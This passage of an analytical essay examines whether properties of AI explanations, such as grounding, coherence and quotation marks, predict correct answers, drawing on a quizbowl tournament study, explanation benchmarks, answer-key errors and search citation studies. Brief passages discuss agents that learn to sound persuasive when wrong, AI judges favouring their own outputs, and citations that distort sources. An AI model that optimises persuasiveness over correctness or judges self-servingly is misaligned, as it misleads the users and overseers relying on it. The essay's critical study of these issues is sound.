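Grouping by model is harder to correct, because studies seldom include many models. Gor and colleagues had 16 AI agents, whose accuracy on the questions ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. If the most accurate agents happened to use more quotation marks, quotation marks would appear to predict correct answers, but the study would effectively have only 16 observations of that habit, however many answers it contained. Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a minimum of about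 50 groups, and report that with 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent have an actual rate of 8 to 12 per cent. Across 57 properties that don't predict correctness, that would mean about five to seven false positives instead of three.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual confidence intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that they also fail when questions come in related groups. Adjusting for small samples or related questions does not remove the influence of question difficulty. That requires comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

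### Errors in the answer key

Every measure so far depends on marking answers as correct or incorrect, and some of those marks are wrong. These errors distort the measures more as models improve. Suppose grounding has a true AUROC of 0.70 for each of three models, but the answer key is wrong for 5 per cent of questions, and graders mark correct answers to those questions as incorrect. Among 1,000 answers from the model with a base rate of 60 per cent, graders mark 30 correct answers as incorrect along with 400 real errors, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.69. For the model at 90 per cent, they mark 45 correct answers as incorrect along with 100 real errors, and it falls to 0.64. For a model that is really right 98 per cent of the time, the counts are 49 correct answers and 20 real errors, and it falls to 0.56.

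The problem can be more severe for the strongest current models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six benchmarks on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 cases were due to faults in the question, the key or the grading, and only four were errors by the model. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for *P* ÷ (3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P* ÷ 18. Faulty keys are especially likely among questions selected this way. But if a study used those 152 answers as its "incorrect" group, and the mislabelled answers were as well grounded as other correct ones, a property with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score about 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

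Older and easier benchmarks have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on four of them, including the school-mathematics set GSM8K, the share of badly written or mislabelled questions exceeded the error rate reported for the best models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced mistakes from GSM8K and the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro into later benchmarks built from them. Two studies that reach the same result on different benchmarks may therefore share some of the same wrong labels.

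Random marking errors make a real predictor look weak. Errors that depend on the property are worse, because they can make a useless predictor look good. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove both points and show the second in practice. They tested eight measures of a model's uncertainty against seven ways of grading its answers. Some of the graders compare an answer's wording with a reference and favour short answers. With those graders, answer length predicted correctness about as well as purpose-built uncertainty measures did, but with AI judges as graders, it ranked last.

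AI judges agreed best with human markers in that study, and Santilli and colleagues recommend them for grading. But they warn that if the same model grades the answers and helps produce the scores being tested, its mistakes may affect both and inflate the association between them. For example, a judge that mistakes a fluent wrong answer for a right one may also rate its explanation as highly coherent, and the resulting AUROC would partly measure the judge's consistency.

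## A live quiz tournament in which 57 properties were tested

Gor and colleagues tested 57 properties of explanations that people read while competing in quizbowl, an academic trivia contest for teams. According to the organisers' page, QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, the two tournaments were held in person on 14 June 2025 and online on 21 June. The 23 human players had 3.2 years of competitive experience on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams and played 24 games.

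Each team also drafted two AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents, which outside participants had built in a four-week open competition. Some agents made a single call to a model such as GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. Others chained up to four calls, often to different models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp and RodeRunner.

Players saw the explanations in the bonus rounds. A team that won a buzzer question earned a bonus question in three parts. For each part, the team first agreed on a guess without help. The players then saw two AI answers, each with a stated confidence and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Gor and colleagues recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

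The question writers aimed for material that neither the players nor the AI teammates could easily answer alone. The players' first guess was right 42.8 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate 59.4 per cent, and the team's final answer 81.7 per cent. The final figure is slightly better than the 77.6 per cent a team would have scored by picking a correct AI teammate whenever there was one. Teams rarely over-relied on the AI, dropping a correct guess for a wrong AI answer in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they could have. They under-relied on it, failing to take up a correct AI answer after a wrong guess, in 3.9 per cent.

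The explanations differed in origin as well as style because the researchers did not design them. In one agent, Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed the answer, two GPT models scored it and set the confidence, and Command-R wrote the explanation. Because Command-R did not choose the answer, its explanation could be faithful only by chance.

### The properties and the two outcomes

| Group | Properties | Examples |
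|---|---|---|
| Surface language | 15 | Word count, Flesch reading ease, share of nouns |
| Structure | 9 | Quotation marks, mentions of a "clue", "because" |
| Overlap with the question | 8 | Shared words, shared names, embedding similarity |
| Expressed certainty | 6 | Hedges, modal verbs, match between wording and stated confidence |
| Interaction style | 6 | "I think", "consider", addressing the reader as "you" |
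| Reasoning patterns | 5 | "rules out", "typical", "most likely" |
| Rated by GPT-4o | 8 | Question understanding, grounding, coherence |

Programs computed the first 49 properties, though the appendix names only 13 of the 15 in the surface group. GPT-4o rated the other eight. Three of these were question understanding (whether the explanation showed a grasp of what the question asked), grounding (whether it cited specific clues), and coherence (whether it moved logically from the clues to the answer). The remaining five were displayed expertise, transparency and depth of reasoning, overconfidence, and whether the explanation supported the stated answer.

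For each property, Gor and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions that included no other property. One predicted whether the AI answer was correct, and the other predicted which of two AI explanations the players selected. According to the version of the paper published in July 2026, the sample was 3,720 answers for correctness and 90 cases for selection. Two AI answers for each of 1,440 decisions would make only 2,880, and Gor and colleagues do not explain where the other 840 came from.

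### What predicted correct answers and what players selected

The published version ranks the fifteen best properties for each outcome. A dash in the table means that the property is not among those fifteen. The lowest figures in the rankings are 59 per cent for correctness and 56 per cent for selection.

| Property | Accuracy, AI correctness | Accuracy, human selection |
|---|---|---|
| Question understanding (GPT-4o) | 76% | – |
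| Grounding (GPT-4o) | 74% | 58% |
| Displayed expertise (GPT-4o) | 74% | 56% |
| Match between wording and stated confidence | 74% | – |
| Coherence (GPT-4o) | 72% | – |
| Transparency (GPT-4o) | 71% | – |
| Modal verbs | 65% | – |
| Flesch reading ease | 59% | – |
| Word overlap, as a share of the explanation | 59% | 59% |
| Word overlap, as a count | – | 63% |
| Similarity to the question (embeddings) | – | 66% |
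| Phrases such as "I think" | – | 70% |
| Quotation marks | – | 70% |

About 59 per cent of the AI answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be as accurate as using Flesch reading ease. Question understanding adds about 17 percentage points to that, grounding and displayed expertise 15, and coherence 13. With 3,720 answers, these gains are far too large to be sampling error, and overfitting is not much of a worry with one property at a time. Gor and colleagues describe no held-out test, but they may have used one, because they mention accuracies as low as 44 per cent for selection and a regression seldom does that badly on the data used to fit it.

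For both comprehensibility and grounding, GPT-4o's rating in the table predicted correctness better than the computed measure did. For comprehensibility, Flesch reading ease gained nothing over the base rate, while GPT-4o's rating of transparency, meaning how explicit and easy to follow the reasoning was, reached 71 per cent. For grounding, word overlap gained nothing over the base rate, while GPT-4o's rating reached 74 per cent. GPT-4o may have detected qualities that counting misses, as the judge did in the ferry example, or it may have been able to tell whether the answer was right and marked the explanation accordingly.

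The selection results rest on much less data, only 90 cases. With so few, the best of 57 useless properties would typically reach about 63 per cent by luck, if the properties were independent and the two outcomes equally common. On a simple count, only quotation marks and phrases such as "I think" would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The text and the caption also explain the filled and hollow markers in the results chart differently, so the direction of some effects is uncertain. For example, players may have either favoured or avoided explanations containing "I think".

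Gor and colleagues stress that grounding is the only property in the top ten for both outcomes. But it ranks ninth for selection, and its 58 per cent is 52 of 90 cases, which is well within what coin-flipping would produce. They do give a good anecdote in its favour from an online game. Magicarp agreed with the players' own guess at 95 per cent confidence, and another agent gave a different answer at 80 per cent. The players read both explanations, preferred the second agent's citation because it came from the question text, and switched to the right answer. Gor and colleagues also report that players switched away from wrong guesses 12 per cent more when explanations cited specific clues.

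Agreement between answers probably mattered more to the players than anything in the explanations. There were only 31 cases in which a team guessed wrong, one AI teammate agreed with the guess and the other had the right answer. The team failed to take the right answer in 64.5 per cent of these cases, which account for about half of all the missed opportunities in the tournament. A regression on a single property of the explanation does not account for which answer the players already believed.

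### Choosing by stated confidence

One of the paper's authors, an experienced trivia player, watched the recordings and noted what each team cited when it revised its answer. The count covers 682 revised decisions in which there was a real choice and at least one available answer was correct. In 55 per cent of them, the two AI teammates agreed and the team took their answer, which was right every time. This perfect record overstates how reliable agreement is, because the count leaves out cases in which every available answer was wrong.

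The other 307 decisions break down as follows. The case counts are worked out from the published percentages.

| What the team went by | Cases | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| Nothing identifiable | 22 | 50.0% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| Stated confidence | 11 | 54.5% |

Choosing by stated confidence worked in 6 cases out of 11. The main text gives 52.3 per cent instead of 54.5, and describes confidence as barely better than chance. Eleven cases are too few to support that conclusion or much else, because the 95 per cent interval runs from about 23 to 83 per cent. The comparison also specifically tests whether stated confidence is comparable between agents. An agent might well be right more often when it states 90 per cent confidence than when it states 60, even if its answers at 90 are right less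 often than another agent's at 80.

The match between wording and stated confidence reached 74 per cent accuracy, but it may mostly measure stated confidence, which is not among the 57 properties. If most explanations were worded confidently, the match would be close whenever stated confidence was high. In that case, stated confidence contained a good deal of information about correctness that the 11 decisions were too few to show.

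When teams relied on an explanation, they were right in 25 of 30 cases. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that people trust surface features, such as quotation marks, instead of the qualities that go with correct answers. Thirty cases are few, and players who cited an explanation may have recognised the answer once they saw it. But the count gives no sign that explanations often misled them. It did happen elsewhere in the tournaments. QANTA describes teams that had discussed Luxembourg for a question about capital cities and then shifted towards the AI suggestions, Bonn and Brussels.

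### Whether GPT-4o was marking the answer

One of GPT-4o's eight ratings was whether an explanation supported the stated answer, so it must have seen the agents' answers for at least that rating. Gor and colleagues do not say whether it gave all eight ratings in response to one prompt, or whether that prompt included the accepted answer. They say they have released their scripts, which should settle both points.

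Even without the accepted answer, GPT-4o could have worked out its own. Suppose that it ignored the explanations entirely and gave a high mark for understanding whenever an agent's answer matched the one it would have given. If it matched 70 per cent of the correct answers and 15 per cent of the incorrect ones, its marks would predict correctness with an accuracy of

0.59 × 0.70 + 0.41 × 0.85 = 0.76.

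The figures of 70 and 15 are invented, but they are plausible for questions that the agents answered correctly 59 per cent of the time. A score of 76 per cent is therefore possible without any information from the explanation.

Psychologists call the general problem a halo effect, in which an overall impression of something influences the ratings of its separate attributes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike in 1920. AI judges can show something similar. For *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, language models and people rated how simple each text was and how well it preserved the original meaning. The correlation between the two scores was above 0.8 for the models and 0.25 for the people.

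A high correlation between marks does not prove a halo, since a text that is good in one way is often good in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore removes the part of each mark that a statistical model can predict and correlates what is left. On the first of two sets of essays, this leftover correlation was 0.19 for the median AI judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second set, it was 0.37 for the median judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. The AI judges had a halo, but none had a larger one than the more halo-prone human, so replacing GPT-4o with people would not necessarily have reduced the halo.

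*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) comes closer to the tournament because it compares judges' ratings with a computable outcome. Models explained why someone's request had been denied, and an explanation counted as valid if changing the facts it named would get the request allowed. Three AI judges rated whether the reasons were true, whether acting on them would work, and the overall quality, all in a single prompt. The best judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated whether acting on the reasons would work with an AUROC of 0.97. The overall quality rating, which came immediately afterwards, did about as well. The judges may have based it partly on the rating they had just given, although it is also reasonable to rate advice poorly if it doesn't work.

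Two other tendencies of AI judges would push GPT-4o's marks in the same direction. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review, cites research in which judges often followed their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. A judge could easily read "understanding of what the question asks" as "gets the question right". The second tendency is fallacy oversight, one of the biases listed in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines it as ignoring errors in the steps and looking only at whether the final result is correct. A judge with this bias would give an explanation that reached the right answer high marks for coherence even if its steps contained errors.

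But the tournament results give some evidence that GPT-4o judged at least some of the properties separately. If it had simply marked answers right or wrong, all eight of its ratings should have predicted correctness. Three of them (depth, overconfidence and whether the explanation supports the answer) are missing from the top fifteen and so presumably scored 59 per cent or less. A careful judge would find little difference between right and wrong answers on the last of these, because a wrong answer can follow from wrong reasoning, as it did in Akimitsu's economics problems. The evidence would be weaker if nearly every explanation got full marks for supporting its answer, since a rating that hardly varies can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

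The influence can also run the other way, from the explanation to the verdict on the answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI judges changed their verdicts on the same answer about an image when a plausible explanation came with it. In the tournament, this would have raised the marks of wrong answers with persuasive explanations and made the link with correctness look weaker than it is.

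The usual remedy for a halo effect is to ask about one property at a time. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for scoring with AI judges, makes a separate call for each criterion, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments in its main comparison for the same reason. This stops one mark from influencing the next, but a judge can still recognise a wrong answer in each call and let that affect every mark. Removing the answer from the prompt only partly helps, because explanations usually state it.

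A better check would be to have GPT-4o answer all the questions itself and measure how well agreement with its answers predicts correctness. If agreement alone reached 76 per cent, the rating of question understanding would have added nothing. Researchers could also look separately at the questions GPT-4o gets wrong, but a drop in predictive value there would be hard to interpret. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably either, so the marks could lose their predictive value on those questions even without any leak.

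### Whether the properties pick out the stronger agents

Each agent had its own prompts and presumably its own style, so a property common among the stronger agents could predict correct answers merely by indicating which agent wrote the explanation.

The agents' accuracies ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. If they were spread evenly over that range, the best prediction from agent identity alone would be "correct" for every agent above 50 per cent and "incorrect" for every agent below it. This would be right 63 per cent of the time, against a base rate of 55. Most of the weaker properties in the ranking predict about this well, including references to a position in the question (63 per cent) and comparisons such as "similar to" (62 per cent). Agent identity could predict better only if the agents' accuracies were bunched at the extremes. If every agent were at either 30 or 80 per cent, with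 an overall average of 59, predictions from identity alone would be right 76 per cent of the time. That arrangement is unlikely, so agent identity probably does not explain all of the result for question understanding, but it could explain a good part of it.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* compared results pooled across models with results within a single model. Judges' ratings of whether the reasons were true predicted whether the answer was correct with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62 when explanations from 20 models were pooled, but only 0.51 to 0.55 within a single model. Most of this already weak link came from differences between models.

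GPT-4o's ratings as a judge are harder to interpret because it was also a contestant. Of the eight bonus agents whose make-up the paper lists, two ran entirely on GPT-4o and four more used its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. *Justice or Prejudice?* includes a preference for one's own output among the known biases of AI judges, and *Play Favorites* (2025) gives a statistical method for measuring it. If GPT-4o gave higher ratings to explanations in its own style, and the agents built on it were right more often than the one built on Command-R, that preference alone would make its ratings predict correctness.

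The same problem affects the selection results. Teams had no information about the agents at the start, but they learned quickly. In the in-person tournament, the order in which they drafted agents had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the agents' bonus points. A team that had come to trust an agent would tend to select its explanations. If that agent often quoted the question, quotation marks would appear to influence the players' selections even if they had no effect.

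Question difficulty could also account for the result. The published percentages imply that both AI teammates were right in about 41 per cent of decisions and both were wrong in about 22 per cent. If their successes had been unrelated, the figures would have been about 35 and 16. Some questions were evidently easier for all the agents, and easy questions may bring out well-grounded explanations. In the remaining 36 per cent of decisions, or roughly 520, one teammate was right and the other wrong. Comparing the two explanations within those decisions would remove the effect of difficulty. Adding each agent's overall accuracy to the regression would deal with much of the name-tag problem. Gor and colleagues report neither analysis.

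### What the tournament can support

Gor and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They warn that their design can reveal correlations but cannot establish causes, since agents that state high confidence may also write better explanations or face easier questions. They call for experiments that randomly vary confidence and explanation quality. They also caution that 23 players and 16 agents are too few to detect subtle differences between individuals, and that a trivia contest may not resemble medical diagnosis or legal review. The questions were designed to exploit known weaknesses of AI systems, and the models are now far behind the best available. TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* announced a second tournament for June 2026, with photographs, maps and diagrams among the clues, where researchers could test the same properties on newer agents.

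Their data don't fully support their practical advice. They recommend that AI systems anchor explanations in evidence by referring to specific clues and quotations, because grounding predicts both correctness and trust. But telling an agent to cite clues could change how it writes without changing how often it is right. Quotation marks were among the strongest predictors of what players selected, but not among the top fifteen predictors of correctness. An agent that learned to quote the question in every explanation might only become more persuasive, including when it was wrong.

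## Benchmark studies of grounding and coherence

In the quiz tournament, GPT-4o may have marked some explanations highly because it recognised the right answer. Some benchmarks supply the evidence with the question, so a marker can check the explanation against a text or an image instead of relying on knowledge of the subject. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022), an early study of this kind from before the release of ChatGPT, examined two properties of explanations. An explanation was factual if it was true to the supplied text, which is grounding. It was consistent if a human reader would see the answer as following from it, which is one part of coherence.

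"The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning" tested OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002, all long obsolete, on three sets of 250 questions. Synth consists of invented puzzles. Given sentences such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student", the model has to say who hangs out with a student. AdvHotpot questions require facts from two Wikipedia passages, which are mixed with two misleading ones. In E-SNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The prompts contained worked examples with an explanation either before or after each answer, and the models followed the same order.

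A program checked the Synth explanations, which follow a fixed pattern. Ye and Durrett marked InstructGPT's explanations for the other two datasets, E-SNLI and AdvHotpot, by hand. They marked only consistency for E-SNLI, because its explanations often rely on common sense. They both marked 100 of the AdvHotpot explanations, and their agreement on factuality was high (kappa = 0.85).

One AdvHotpot question is how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. InstructGPT's explanation names the right manga but gives its chapter count as 64, which is the count for a different title in the text. The answer "64" is consistent with the explanation, which is not factual. Another question is whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The explanation correctly gives their birth years as 1835 and 1808, then concludes that Atzerodt was older, so it is factual but inconsistent.

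The table shows how often each property matched correctness for InstructGPT. A property matched if it was present and the answer was right, or if it was absent and the answer was wrong.

| Task and order | Correct answers | Factuality matches | Consistency matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvHotpot, explanation first | 62.0% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| AdvHotpot, answer first | 54.0% | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| Synth, explanation first | 58.4% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
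| Synth, answer first | 54.8% | 89.6% | 57.2% |
| E-SNLI, answer first | 62.0% | – | 62.0% |

Factuality usually predicted whether the answer was correct better than consistency did. In the first row, the percentages imply that 152 of 199 factual explanations came with a correct answer (76 per cent), compared with 3 of 51 nonfactual ones (6 per cent). A nonfactual explanation therefore predicted a wrong answer much more reliably than a factual one predicted a correct answer. The AUROC works out at about 0.74 for factuality and 0.59 for consistency. Consistency did slightly better on Synth when the explanation came first, because InstructGPT often gave answers there that did not follow from the facts it stated.

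These results are close to a best case for grounding because the text contains the answer and the explanation usually repeats it, as in "Mary, because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle". On Synth, an explanation that is both factual and consistent guarantees a right answer, so checking the explanation amounts to checking the answer.

### Using factuality to correct answers

Ye and Durrett then used factuality to improve the answers. On Synth, they went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and chose the first one with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4 to 74.8 per cent.

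For the other two sets, they had no program that could check facts, so they used word overlap as a substitute. On E-SNLI, the score *v* was the share of the explanation's words that also appeared in the first sentence. On AdvHotpot, they compared each sentence of the explanation with each passage and kept its highest overlap. The explanation as a whole took the score of its worst sentence, since one false sentence is enough to make it nonfactual. They fed the score into a small model along with the probabilities *p* that InstructGPT gave to its answers:

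*p̂* = softmax(*W*[*p*; *v*] + *b*).

Here [*p*; *v*] is the list of probabilities followed by the score, *W* and *b* are numbers fitted on a few dozen labelled examples, and softmax converts the results into new probabilities that add up to 1. The answer with the highest new probability can differ from the original top answer.

With 128 labelled examples, accuracy on E-SNLI rose from 59.4 to 65.4 per cent when the recalibration used the probabilities alone, and to 68.5 per cent when it also used the overlap score. With only 32 examples, adding the overlap score did not improve accuracy. On AdvHotpot, the aim was to let the model skip questions it was likely to get wrong. Accuracy averaged over every possible share of questions answered rose from 64.4 to 68.8 per cent with 64 labelled examples.

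Most of the improvement on E-SNLI thus came from the probabilities. Ye and Durrett themselves call word overlap a weak signal.

### Checking an explanation against an image

Word overlap is no use when the evidence is a photograph. He and colleagues devised two scores for explanations of answers to image questions. Visual fidelity measures grounding:

1. GPT-4o reads the question, the answer and the explanation, and writes a yes-or-no question for each visual detail that the explanation mentions. "Yes" always confirms the detail.
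2. GPT-4o looks at the image and answers each of these questions separately.
3. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions.

Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other options:

1. GPT-4o masks every mention of an answer option in the explanation, so that naming the answer earns nothing.
2. It combines the original question with each option to make a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon".
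3. An entailment model estimates the probability that the masked explanation implies each statement.
4. The score is the probability for the chosen option divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the options.

In one example, a model must identify the time of day in a photo. It wrongly answers "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows suggesting the sun is at its highest. Visual fidelity is 0.50 because the image does not support the claim about the sun. The explanation does not give the clock's time, so it also fits the right answer, "afternoon". The entailment probabilities are 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, 0.01 for morning and almost 0 for dawn. Contrastiveness is noon's share of their total, 0.98 ÷ 1.71, or 0.57.

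Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation leads to the stated answer and to no other. It is closer to coherence than to grounding because the entailment model is not given the image.

He and colleagues checked parts of this procedure by hand. In a sample of 210 verification questions, about 95 per cent matched the explanation and image, and GPT-4o answered about 95 per cent correctly. The final scores agreed only moderately with two human experts, with a kappa of about 0.5 for visual fidelity and 0.4 for contrastiveness.

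### Five scores on three benchmarks

He and colleagues compared the two scores with three older ones. Simulatability is the probability that the masked explanation implies the chosen answer, nearly the same as the numerator of the contrastiveness fraction. Informativeness is 1 if the explanation adds anything to the question and answer, and 0 otherwise. Commonsense plausibility comes from Vera, a model that rates how well a text agrees with everyday knowledge.

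The study tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. A-OKVQA has questions about everyday photographs, VizWiz has questions that blind and low-vision people asked about pictures on their phones, and MMMU-Pro has exam-style questions from many academic subjects. The models generated their explanations after the answer on A-OKVQA and VizWiz, and before it on MMMU-Pro.

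The table gives the average score for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, averaged over the three models.

| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Informativeness | 0.017 | −0.009 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Commonsense plausibility | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

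Informativeness and plausibility barely predict correctness. Nearly every explanation adds information to the question, whether the answer is right or wrong. The false explanation for "noon" is also plausible, since the sun is highest around noon, and it received a plausibility score of 0.88 from Vera.

He and colleagues conclude that their two scores separate right from wrong answers better than the older ones, but the lead over simulatability is small. Simulatability had a larger gap between right and wrong answers than visual fidelity did on A-OKVQA, and a larger gap than either new score on MMMU-Pro. The gaps are also not adjusted for how widely each score varies, so a gap of 0.119 does not necessarily mean better separation than a gap of 0.100.

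Visual fidelity was the most consistent measure across benchmarks, though not across models. Its gap was between 0.169 and 0.240 for LLaVA, the weakest model, and between 0.024 and 0.090 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap may have been smaller because it checked its own explanations and could misread the image the same way twice. With Qwen as the checker, the gap for GPT-4o's explanations rose from 0.085 to 0.156 on A-OKVQA and from 0.024 to 0.104 on VizWiz. With a small Gemma model, it fell to 0.044 and −0.048, respectively. The gap therefore depends on the checker, but these results don't show that self-checking made GPT-4o's gap smaller.

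For LLaVA, He and colleagues also had access to the model's internal probability for its answer. On A-OKVQA, this probability had a larger gap than visual fidelity (0.252 against 0.181). On the harder MMMU-Pro, its gap was 0.055, too small to distinguish from zero, while the gap for visual fidelity was 0.169. Comparing the explanation with the image therefore seems to add information that the model's confidence lacks on hard questions. In a user study, the scores also helped people who could not see the image decide which answers to believe.

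### Valid answers that the key rejects

On VizWiz, GPT-4o's explanations scored higher for wrong answers than for right ones on simulatability (−0.130, right minus wrong), informativeness (−0.113) and contrastiveness (−0.097). Only the simulatability difference was statistically significant.

He and colleagues trace this mainly to the answer key. Asked what a photo showed, GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" and pointed to a bank's logo on one of the towers. The key listed answers such as "tall buildings" and "skyscrapers", so the answer counted as wrong despite a visual fidelity of 1. An expert inspected 20 GPT-4o answers that were counted as errors but had a visual fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid. The expert did the same for Qwen and LLaVA and judged 5 of 20 and 3 of 20 valid, respectively, for these models, whose shorter and simpler answers were closer to the key.

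Random errors in the answer key would only shrink a gap towards zero, so the sign could change only if the rejected answers had better explanations than the accepted ones. This is plausible because a more specific answer, such as "downtown Toronto", needs more specific evidence. But the expert looked only at cases with high visual fidelity, so probably less than 60 per cent of all GPT-4o's supposed errors were valid answers.

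Contrastiveness had a further problem on VizWiz, where the questions have no answer options, so GPT-4o had to invent three wrong options for each. When He and colleagues replaced the original wrong options on A-OKVQA with invented ones, the average gap fell from 0.258 to 0.127. The invented options were closer in meaning to the right answer, and some may have been right. For a question about the coating on a cake, the listed answer was "frosting" and one of the invented options was "buttercream".

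In physics, Ansari and colleagues avoid the first problem by sorting apparent mistakes into model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors before counting them. Marking "Downtown Toronto" wrong would be a grader error, because the question and key are acceptable and the answer is right. A score gap that counted only model errors as mistakes would be a fairer test of visual fidelity on VizWiz.

### Answers backed by sources

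Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested the accuracy of the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results, and whether the linked pages supported them. It ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by the linked pages also rose, from 37 to 56 per cent.

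A newer system can thus be right more often while its answers are less well grounded. Oumi's strict standard partly explains this, because it required the linked pages to support every claim in an overview, including details the question had not asked for. Oumi used its own model to do the checking, and Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble ordinary searches. Oumi also does not report how many of the wrong answers were fully supported, so its figures can't show whether support predicts correctness.

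Extra claims cause the same difficulty in systems that answer questions about long conversation histories. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) used an AI judge to check answers from four such systems without seeing the reference answers. The conversation supported the central claim in 76 to 82 per cent of answers. Some answers matched the reference but added unsupported claims, so the paper treats correctness and grounding as distinct properties.

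Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, provide data for both right and wrong answers. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. Seven model configurations received the same ten search results for each question, including a page with the current fact. The cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations when the answer was out of date, and in 6 of 694 when it was current. As a predictor of out-of-date answers, contradiction by the cited page has an AUROC of about 0.90, far higher than that of factuality on AdvHotpot.

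The test favours grounding as a predictor of correctness because an up-to-date page was always available. A model that cited the page but gave the old answer from memory contradicted its own source. A grounding check misses the error when the source is as outdated as the answer. In a separate test with live web search in August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It said he was and cited an article on PayPal's own website that agreed, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

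Search results often contain outdated information of this kind. For 33 of 47 sports facts, at least one of the short previews under the links listed the player's former club. When open-weight models answered sports questions from these previews without opening a page, 20.2 per cent of their answers were out of date.

A source can also mislead by leaving something out. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that received passages about 2018 that didn't mention fundraising, and concluded that none had taken place. Nothing in the passages contradicts that answer, so to notice the mistake, a checker has to ask whether the passages would have mentioned fundraising if it had happened.

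In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts assessed individual statements by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1. Statements that cited a relevant passage were factual more often than those that cited an irrelevant passage or a source the model had supplied itself. GPT-4o was less sensitive to poor passages than Llama-3.1, presumably because it could rely on its own medical knowledge.

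*Verified Misguidance* (2026) measured citation failures in AI systems with web search. About 30.6 per cent of citations distorted their source, and 27.1 per cent pointed to sources unsuited to the subject. Comparing the answer with the linked page can expose a distortion but may miss an unsuitable source, because the page may fully support the answer.

### Right answers with invalid steps

In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), human annotators judged each step in 437 reasoning traces from ten models. A step passed if it was stated in the supplied text or followed from it. Of the traces with at least one failed step, 49.5 per cent still reached the correct answer.

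Answers nevertheless seem to have been wrong more often when a step failed. On questions from logic exams, traces with a failed step reached the right answer 47.3 per cent of the time, while the score for all traces was about 70 per cent. The comparison is rough because the overall score gives partial credit. Pham and colleagues also chose traces on which AI judges had disagreed, so the percentages may be quite different for ordinary traces.

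The researchers also tested whether better grounding makes answers more accurate. They trained three small models with a reward for right answers, then retrained them from the start with an additional reward for steps that kept to the text. The additional reward raised the answer score in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. This is causal evidence, though the effects are small and another round of training might reverse some of them. With the reward for right answers alone, the smallest model's answers improved while the grounding of its steps got worse.

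Recent models make fewer of these errors even on much harder questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. Physicists and AI models looked for the earliest false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

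| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No error found | 130 | 0 |
| Error in the reasoning | 24 | 83 |

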